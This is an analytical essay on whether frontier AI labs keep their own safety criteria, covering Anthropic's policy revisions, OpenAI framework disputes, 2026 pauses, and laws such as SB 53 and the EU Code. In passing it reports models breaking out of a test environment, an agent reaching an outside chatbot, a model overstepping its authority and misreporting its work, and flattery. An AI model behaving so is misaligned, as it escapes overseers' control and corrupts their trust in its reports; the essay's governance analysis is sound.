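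The clause reflects the argument that one lab's strict safeguards prevent less harm once a rival has launched. But it could let safeguards fall a long way. If OpenAI's protection rated 10 and a rival released a comparable model rated 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective. A third lab with the same clause could do likewise, so the least careful developer would roughly set the level of protection for all of them. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

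Anthropic had a similar exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the footnotes as it grew. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help stop it. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

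OpenAI's clause is the narrower of the two later clauses because it requires an actual release and a public notice. OpenAI has had little need to rely on it so far. When it released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, it argued that its own safeguards were sufficient and did not appeal to a rival's lower standards.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known promise of this kind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced the company's safety procedures. Anthropic also presented the policy as a promise to the public that it would neither train nor release a potentially catastrophic model without safeguards that kept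 the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0, in force from February 24, 2026, replaced this with narrower duties.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Pause training and deployment | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Future safeguards | Described for two levels beyond current abilities | Described for the next level only |
| Threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
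| Duty at that threshold | Make a case that the risks are acceptable | Pursue stated safety goals; the case becomes a recommendation for the whole industry |
| Protection of weights against the most capable states | A commitment for later models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Reports on overall risk | None of this kind | Every three to six months, including some internal models |

Although the new policy was weaker in some respects, Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them regardless of what competitors did. It also began to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but calls "not hard commitments". By April it had met two of these goals by launching several ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention.

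Besides the argument about competitors, Williams and Freund report a reason for the change that is more relevant to designing criteria. If a lab faces heavy burdens once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, it has an incentive not to declare it.

On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. In the same notice, it admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessment "than we would like". It had promised to report on the risk of sabotage for each stronger model instead of relying only on that assessment, and it published such a report. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold and kept only the higher one. Anthropic may have been right both times, but outsiders saw it remove a threshold soon after admitting that it was becoming hard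 to rule out that a model had crossed it.

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to Anthropic's new policy, then grew more positive. They had never thought a pause very likely, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. Their most serious criticism is that, in the years before the change, Anthropic failed to correct the many readers who took its pledge as binding, although a footnote had always made it conditional. They also worry that other companies will cite the change when they weaken their own frameworks, without adding reports like Anthropic's.

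Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a defender of the change who preferred responding flexibly over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to oversee its public mission. This process is slower than an executive decision, but everyone involved is part of Anthropic's own governance.

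#### When version 3.0 would still require a delay

Anthropic promises to delay in only one situation, when it has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Since Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, the delay would usually be short.

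Anthropic must also delay if all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety and Anthropic can't match them. This requirement doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make a strong argument. If each of five competitors had an independent 80% chance of being able to make one, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that all five could.

Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That was never in doubt, and it doesn't help outsiders predict when the company will pause. Amodei promised more broadly in his November 30 essay, as quoted by WPXI, that if the company ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". In Zvi's view, Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out that it no longer could. The promise has no test or threshold, so it is even less specific than the pledge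 the company dropped.

### Arguments about what the promise covered

In spring 2025, Google and OpenAI got into disputes over a promise that they and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases" within the agreement's scope. The agreement covered models more powerful than any then available.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without such a report. It called the release experimental and published a short model card about three weeks later, which critics found thin on safety. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing Google of breaking similar commitments it had made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. By then it had published a longer technical report, and the dispute ended without a ruling or penalty.

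An experimental label doesn't change the risk much if the public can use the model. If "release" means making a model available to people outside the lab, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. Because the promise didn't define the word, the company could date the release from a later, more formal launch.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate system card because the model wasn't at the frontier. OpenAI's o3, released the same week, was more capable, which made the decision easier to defend. A month later, the company launched a web page of safety test results that included GPT-4.1. The outcome was reasonable, but OpenAI itself decided whether its promise applied to the model, and it did so on the day of release.

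#### The complaints about GPT-5.3-Codex and its successors

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was more serious, because California's SB 53 had by then made it illegal for large developers to ignore their own published frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires protections against a misaligned model, which might deceive its users, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity and released it, apparently without these protections.

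*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. OpenAI answered that its framework required the extra protections only if high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework was ambiguous and pointed to the model's safety report, which explained how OpenAI interpreted it.

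OpenAI published the clarification with the model that benefited from it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the original text wasn't ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI's reading also made the dispute depend on long-range autonomy, for which the company had no definitive test. It relied on substitute tests and on the judgement of its staff, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing long tasks alone. If a safeguard depends on whether a model has some ability, a framework should specify what happens when tests are inconclusive. OpenAI treated the absence of clear evidence as a reason not to apply the protections. Six months later, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it treated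 the uncertainty as a reason to apply them.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation of the complaint, and no public decision on it followed.

In September the Midas Project made a simpler accusation. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the same law. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework committed OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers, leaving twelve ratings missing.

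OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the other document explained how its practices fit the rules. The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, so readers couldn't find that rating anywhere else. The critics seem to have the better argument on this point, because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, observed that companies choose the rules themselves and only have to follow them.

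Like OpenAI, Anthropic has two documents. Zvi notes that it wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Having two overlapping documents makes it easier for a lab to answer a complaint about one by pointing to the other.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, but over a different matter. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit concerns the July incident in which models under test broke out of their environment. The state also calls the company's safety promises deceptive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major lab has identified. Neither account presents the suit as a decision on the missing tiers or on GPT-5.3-Codex.

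### The pauses and delays of 2026

Labs also gave things up in 2026. Unless a stated criterion led to these decisions, they aren't evidence of whether criteria can bind a lab.

| Decision | Did a published rule require it? | Reason the lab gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra and pauses some training, August | In part: its framework demands safeguards during development at the Critical level | Astra's cyber abilities and the July incident |
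| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | Only for the training run that went wrong | An agent reached an outside chatbot |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The subjects of its tests were public, but no pass mark was | The model overstepped its authority and misreported its work |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining, announced in November | No: its policy leaves it free to pause | A higher standard of safety |

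The August restrictions come closest to a case of a lab acting on its stated criteria, although the July incident gave OpenAI a separate reason to impose them. They also added substantial overhead. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

In September OpenAI called a general halt to training and evaluating its most capable models, which went well beyond any rule it had published. Its monitoring rules required staff to pause a job after a serious alert, but they didn't require a wider halt. The company made that decision on its own judgement, and by its account the halt was costly.

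OpenAI gave slightly inconsistent explanations for pulling GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain presented the model's faults as a failure to meet a safety bar. But Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Altman, on CNBC, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users.

If Altman's description is right, OpenAI did what any company does with a disappointing product, and the case is weak evidence about safety criteria. The decision could have been both commercial and safety-related, because customers also dislike a model that misreports its work. OpenAI also lost less than a cancelled launch suggests, because it kept the base model, the most expensive part, and hoped to apply further reinforcement learning to it.

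Zvi suggested that Anthropic, which had a strong lead at the time, respond with its own restraint and release no new Opus- or Mythos-level model until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded Astra or Sol or someone else caught up. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Sol on October 7, little more than a week later, so the exception would have applied almost immediately.

#### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

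Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The decision concerned training, though The National opened its report by saying the company was postponing the model's release. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks because it wanted time to protect its weights better and improve alignment. Small-scale research continued in the meantime. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun requiring staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computers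 with tightly restricted access.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January. He did not specify a test for satisfactory progress. ANI reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. That figure measures effort, but to set a criterion, Anthropic would have had to say how many serious issues could remain when training began.

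Anthropic did have a written threshold that might have been relevant. Version 3.0 of its policy counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. WPXI reports that METR, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and that much of the acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic's threshold covers AI ability as a whole and compares it with 2018–2024, while METR looked at a narrower kind of task and used a later baseline. It is still fair to ask how close the company was to the threshold. Amodei described the delay as voluntary, not as a duty under the policy.

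*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical essay from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or would see training begin. It still accepts that the company moved something, because the October 26 prospectus had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there carries legal risk. That risk made the delay easier to believe in the prospectus than in an essay.

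According to the essay, the share price was a poor guide to the cost of the delay, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes on the day of the announcement and index funds had to buy the shares regardless of the news. Anthropic probably lost more from a longer hold. According to the same author, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

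Unlike the other decisions, the 14-day wait sets a rule for later cases. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research may continue if the company has found the model safe for internal use. The wait has a definite length, so Anthropic could breach it. But Anthropic calls the wait a trial, can end it at will, and decides which research counts as safety work. For example, a project to make models follow long instructions more faithfully could reasonably be classed as either safety or capabilities research.

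### Scores for keeping promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed list of criteria and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. The method credits only security that companies disclose, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, and a high score may partly reflect good public relations.

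*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a stated capability threshold at which the company would pause development. This study measured what companies promised, while Wang and colleagues measured what companies showed they had done. Neither study can show how often a lab kept a criterion when doing so was against the lab's interests, because most of the commitments they examined had never faced that conflict.

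### What so few cases can support

No lab in these cases gave up a release solely because a published criterion required it. The August restrictions on Astra are the nearest example, and OpenAI released that model within weeks. Labs were willing to accept delays they had chosen themselves. When a criterion was inconvenient, usually either the lab changed the text or the text contained an exception, and the lab decided whether the exception applied.

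That pattern could easily come from which cases become public. Suppose labs face 100 costly criteria and keep to 95 of them. If journalists report every breach but only one in twenty of the criteria that labs kept, the public will see five breaches and about five kept criteria, and labs will appear to fail about half the time. A lab that stops a training run because of its own rule may never mention it. The error can also go the other way, since a breach during internal use may stay secret.

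Differences in openness also distort the comparison between companies. Anthropic appears often here partly because it keeps a public list of revisions and admits small failures. Critics would have found less to criticize at a lab with a vaguer policy and no changelog.

Nearly all the examples come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the acts of restraint fall within a single year, when both companies had security incidents and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Any of these pressures could have led to a pause even without a safety framework. Anthropic's four-month hold on Mythos was the longest among these cases, and in none of them did a lab's own criterion require it to give up a whole model generation.

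## Laws and contracts that could make a commitment binding

A law can hold a lab to its own criteria without specifying them, as California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) does. Since January 1, 2026, it has required large AI developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

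SB 53 requires the framework to describe the developer's thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, how the developer protects unreleased weights, and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds, and the law gives it a reason to write vaguely. If a lab promised never to release a model that scores above 40% on a named test without named safeguards, it would break the law by releasing one that scored 45% without them. The same release probably wouldn't break the law if the lab had promised only to weigh the evidence carefully.

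SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, though it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 still lets a lab change its framework. The lab has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification, and it can rely on the new wording immediately. Anthropic narrowed a security footnote eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, when the law didn't yet exist. Under SB 53, it could have made the same change, released the model on the same day and published its reasons three weeks after the release. Anthropic may also be able to comply using a document other than its best-known one. Zvi takes the company's separate compliance framework for SB 53 as proof that labs will, if necessary, write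 one text for the law and another "for real".

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act goes further because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whatever their own policies contain. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

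Under that chapter, a developer must set its criteria for acceptable risk in a framework. For each risk, it normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached, and describes the safeguards it expects to need at each. It then compares the model with the criteria, allowing a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must act, for example by restricting the model or keeping it off the market. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, the same four as in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, whose tiers OpenAI left unassigned for GPT-6 Astra.

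This is the closest current law comes to a release criterion fixed in advance. The developer still picks the tiers, makes the comparison and reports the result. The European Commission doesn't approve models before release, but it can decide that the criteria were too weak to satisfy the Act. California's attorney general can't do that under SB 53. A lab that revises its framework has to send the new version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. A lab that leaves the Code would still have to show that it meets the Act's duties in some other way.

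### What the fines are worth

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law, which requires developers to publish a framework and report incidents. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

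| Law | In force | Maximum fine | Can a lab weaken its criteria just before a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Duties since August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It can change the text, but the Commission can reject the new criteria as inadequate |
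| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Probably, since its framework duties resemble California's |

The American fines are tiny relative to a large lab's revenue. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day. At that rate, the company takes in a million dollars about every 16 minutes. The European maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue is about 11 days' revenue for any company.

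Whether a fine deters a lab depends on how much a delay would cost. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so delaying a model is expensive. Suppose a lab loses a tenth of its revenue for as long as it holds back a flagship model. California's fine would then equal the revenue lost in less than three hours of delay, and Europe's maximum fine would equal the revenue lost in about 110 days. A lab that considered only money would break California's rule to avoid almost any delay, but would obey Europe's unless the delay was longer than that or it expected a fine well below the maximum.

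The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Courts can issue orders too, and defying one is far more serious than paying a fine. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger quoted throughout as Zvi, reports that eight US states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. If a judge agreed, OpenAI would need the court's permission to resume testing. Adequate safeguards would then be a binding criterion, though one imposed after an accident.

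A lab can also break its framework without the state finding out. Illinois' SB 315 deals with audits, in which an outsider checks whether a lab did what it was required to do. An auditor could have found the missing tiers within a few hours by comparing OpenAI's framework with the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

### What the law counts as a new model

SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define a substantial modification. Each large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides, so the lab chooses which modifications require a report as well as the criteria for release. The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is harder to avoid because the total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A model pretrained with 0.9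 × 10²⁶ operations crosses the threshold once the developer adds 0.2 × 10²⁶ of reinforcement learning.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are therefore one model under the guidelines, as are o3 and o3-pro. If OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra on the pretraining run behind GPT-6 Astra, those two also count as one model, despite their different names. That wouldn't excuse OpenAI from assessing the later version, because the duties last for the model's whole life, and the Code requires a developer to update its report when it has reason to think that a change has undermined the earlier assessment.

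The guidelines use a different test when one company modifies another's model. The modifier takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, that means more than 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's early reasoning models took at most 30% of the compute used to train the original model. An outside company that had turned GPT-4o into a reasoning model would therefore have stayed below the threshold, even though it had produced one of the largest jumps in ability of the past few years.

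### Calling a large step a small one

If a law required an outside review of each new generation but left the numbering to the labs, a lab could avoid the review by stopping at version 7 and releasing 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3. It wouldn't have to lie, since nobody has defined a generation. A point release can reach a danger threshold that the last whole-number release didn't, as GPT-6.2 Astra did.

Defining a new generation by a measured amount of change instead of by name helps only if the law also fixes the point from which the change is measured. Suppose each release has 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before, and the law requires a review after a fourfold increase. No release would need a review if each were compared with the one before, but the third release after a reviewed model would need one if compared with that model.

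| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the last reviewed model |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 (reviewed) | – | – |
| 7.1 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 7.2 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 7.3 | 1.8 times | 5.8 times |

If the law requires each release to be compared with its predecessor, the lab never needs another review, and after ten such releases its model will be about 360 times ahead of the last one reviewed. If the law requires a comparison with the last reviewed model, version 7.3 needs a review. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the second comparison, while SB 53 lets the lab choose.

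Effective compute is hard to measure, so a regulator would probably want a second trigger based on capability. Any model that reached a capability threshold for the first time would need a full review, even if its name hadn't changed. To know whether a model had reached a threshold, the lab would have to run a short set of tests on every update, including those meant only to adjust the tone. This testing seems justified, because the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users was also supposed to be minor.

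A lab can avoid requirements triggered by release by using the model only internally. SB 53 partly covers this case by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but they don't have to send it before that use begins.

### A label tied to an outside verdict

Private parties can write criteria into a contract, as Microsoft and OpenAI did for the label "AGI". Under the agreement they announced on October 28, 2025, a declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI would take effect only once an independent panel of experts had verified it. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first, while its rights to models and products would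 last until 2032 regardless of the panel's verdict.

The financial part of the arrangement lasted about six months. In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement so that OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a fixed total. This removed the most expensive consequence of the panel's decision. When Greg Brockman said in September that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, he could treat the definition as a matter of opinion partly because so little revenue now depended on it.

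The panel suited that dispute because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration and Microsoft stood to lose, so each had a reason to insist on a judge the other didn't control. Release criteria usually lack such opposed interests, because a lab and its customers both want the new model, and the people it might harm aren't parties to the contract. Even with opposed interests, Microsoft and OpenAI could drop the test as soon as both preferred fixed dates, because the parties to a contract can always agree to change it.

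American contract law also limits how large a penalty a lab can promise. The parties may set damages in advance, but courts generally refuse to enforce a sum far above the loss that the other side could reasonably expect. If an early release would cost a customer $1 million and the public $1 billion, a clause that paid the customer $1 billion would probably fail as a penalty. The customer could recover about $1 million, which would do little to deter the lab.

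### Boards and their powers

A board can stop a release even when no law or contract does. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares, explains that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board.

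The founders hold 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders, including the choice of the remaining directors. Public shareholders get one vote per ordinary share, but together they can't outvote the founders. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) goes further and concludes that they will have no voice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

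Directors who must balance several interests can defend almost any decision they have thought about. Delaware law lets shareholders sue a listed benefit corporation for failing to balance those interests if they hold at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The law gives no such right to people whom the company's models might injure.

OpenAI's safety committee has a somewhat firmer basis. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained undertakings that the committee could require safeguards, up to halting a release. OpenAI can't quietly take that power back, because the attorneys general could reopen the matter. The undertakings require OpenAI to keep a committee that can block a release, but they don't specify which test results should lead it to do so.

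### Promises made to investors

A false statement in a prospectus carries more legal risk than one in a blog post. Under American securities law, investors can recover losses from a company whose registration statement contained a material falsehood, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But liability depends on whether the statement was true when the company made it. If Anthropic honestly described its plans in November and changed them in January, it might owe investors an update, but it wouldn't have to return to the old plan.

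According to a second-hand report, the prospectus says that the call for pacing doesn't describe Anthropic's own timelines. This claim needs more caution than the filing's disclosures about safety and delay. If it is accurate, Anthropic is warning investors not to treat Amodei's essay as company guidance, which is an ordinary precaution before a share sale but would make the essay almost useless as a commitment. Mowshowitz reads the filing similarly, concluding that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but treats the rest of pacing as something for the whole industry.

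Other statements in the filing protect Anthropic's freedom to be careful. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warns in it that safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. A shareholder who read that would find it hard to claim later that a safety delay came as a surprise. But Anthropic also states in the filing, as quoted by the Los Angeles Times, that "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

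Anthropic's firmest obligations give it a reason to move quickly. National Law Review reports that the amended filing of November 2 lists contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, and Yeni Şafak says that the company must pay for much of its rented computing power whatever happens to its business. A lab can be sued much more easily for breaking its contracts with suppliers than for breaking a public promise to be cautious.

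### Amodei's proposals for a law

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including his own company, had mostly sought modest measures such as transparency laws because little else was politically possible, and that these measures were not enough. SB 53 makes labs publish and follow their own rules. Under the five principles that Amodei published on November 30, the government could also overrule the labs.

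- **Risk assessment.** Infocom reports that labs would have to assess internal training and use as well as releases.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the tests. Common Dreams (2026) adds that the government could block a model it found unsafe.
- **Embedded evaluators** with access like an employee's.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A qualified agency could extend the wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).
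- **Pacing.** If a model's abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards hadn't improved to match, the authorities could stop the lab from training or deploying it.

The pacing rule comes closest to a criterion for a new generation. Much like OpenAI's proposed limits, it makes progress in capability conditional on progress in safety, but it also gives somebody the power to say no. The published outline doesn't set the limits or the standard for safeguards. Those would be the hardest parts of the law to write, for the same reasons labs have struggled to write them.

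Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If building a model took no time, so that only the waits limited a lab's pace, a 90-day wait would allow about four rounds of self-improvement a year and a 60-day wait about six. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would allow about 26. If each round made the lab's models 1.3 times as good at research, after a year they would be about 2.9, 4.8 or 900 times as good, respectively. Building a model takes substantial time in practice, so the last figure is an extreme. The waits would matter most if AI shortened the rest of the cycle.

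If a 90-day wait had begun when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it would have lasted until December 2, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so OpenAI couldn't have used Astra to develop its successor at all. A 60-day wait would have left OpenAI 15 days to do so.

Amodei also wants federal law to set minimum rules that states could make stricter, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have followed every regulation. If passing a fixed set of required tests protected a lab from lawsuits, the lab would have no legal reason to act on a danger that the tests had missed.

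### Critics who want more and critics who want less

Common Dreams reports objections from people who think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, calls the waiting periods "too fast" and says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic above partly supports him, since even four rounds a year could nearly triple a lab's research ability.

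Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to case-by-case regulation. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so official tests could give reckless development "a stamp of approval". If they are right, the same problem affects every release criterion based on test results, including those that labs write for themselves. Their argument supports a general halt, but it is weaker as an argument against testing. A test that catches some dangerous models is still useful when the alternative is releasing all of them, provided that nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

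Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill that its lobbyists have promoted would override some state laws and restrict the government's power to block models. Anthropic circulated the draft among congressional offices that autumn, before it leaked. In a response that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that under the draft the Commerce Department would rely on an independent evaluator's assessment to ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards. The court could also halt internal use. Cimino acknowledged that the draft needed work on overriding state law and on "evaluator shopping", in which a lab looks for a lenient assessor.

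Mowshowitz would reverse the order, so that the government blocks the model immediately and the lab argues in court afterwards. He thinks officials already did this with Claude Fable 5, but in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies. He also objects to the draft's definition of catastrophe, which Anthropic took from California law and which requires about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face in July fell far short of both figures.

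According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes the opposite complaint, that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure because Amodei doesn't explain who would restrain the officials in charge of stopping models. He adds that rules only companies with large legal teams can satisfy would protect the incumbents. Infocom reports that President Trump argues strict rules would slow the United States and let China catch up.

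Le Pogam's worry about officials conflicts with Mowshowitz's worry about delay, and which should prevail depends on which mistake does more damage. Officials who wrongly block a model for two weeks deprive the lab of two weeks' sales from it, whereas a court that takes two weeks to block a model that is helping people build weapons may allow permanent harm. That favours letting officials act first in the gravest cases, with a short deadline for a judge to review the order. The complaint about incumbents is weaker while the duties cover only a handful of very large companies, but Epoch AI expects more than 200 models above California's compute threshold by the start of 2030.

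### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump described the firms as agreeing to "self-police". Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

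The Accord may still have some indirect legal effect. If a company signs it and then falsely tells the public that it has complied, that statement could count as deceptive under consumer law or, if it concerns how the company manages catastrophic risk, under SB 53. Withdrawing from the Accord would not expose a company to that charge.

### Agreements between competitors

Labs that agree among themselves to slow down also risk violating American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement that no lab will release its next model before February looks like an agreement to limit output, and courts usually rule those illegal without considering whether the motive was good. A lab that announces its own delay avoids this problem because it has agreed with nobody. A promise to delay if another lab does the same would solve much of the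 problem of trust between labs, but it is legally riskier because two matching promises can amount to an agreement.

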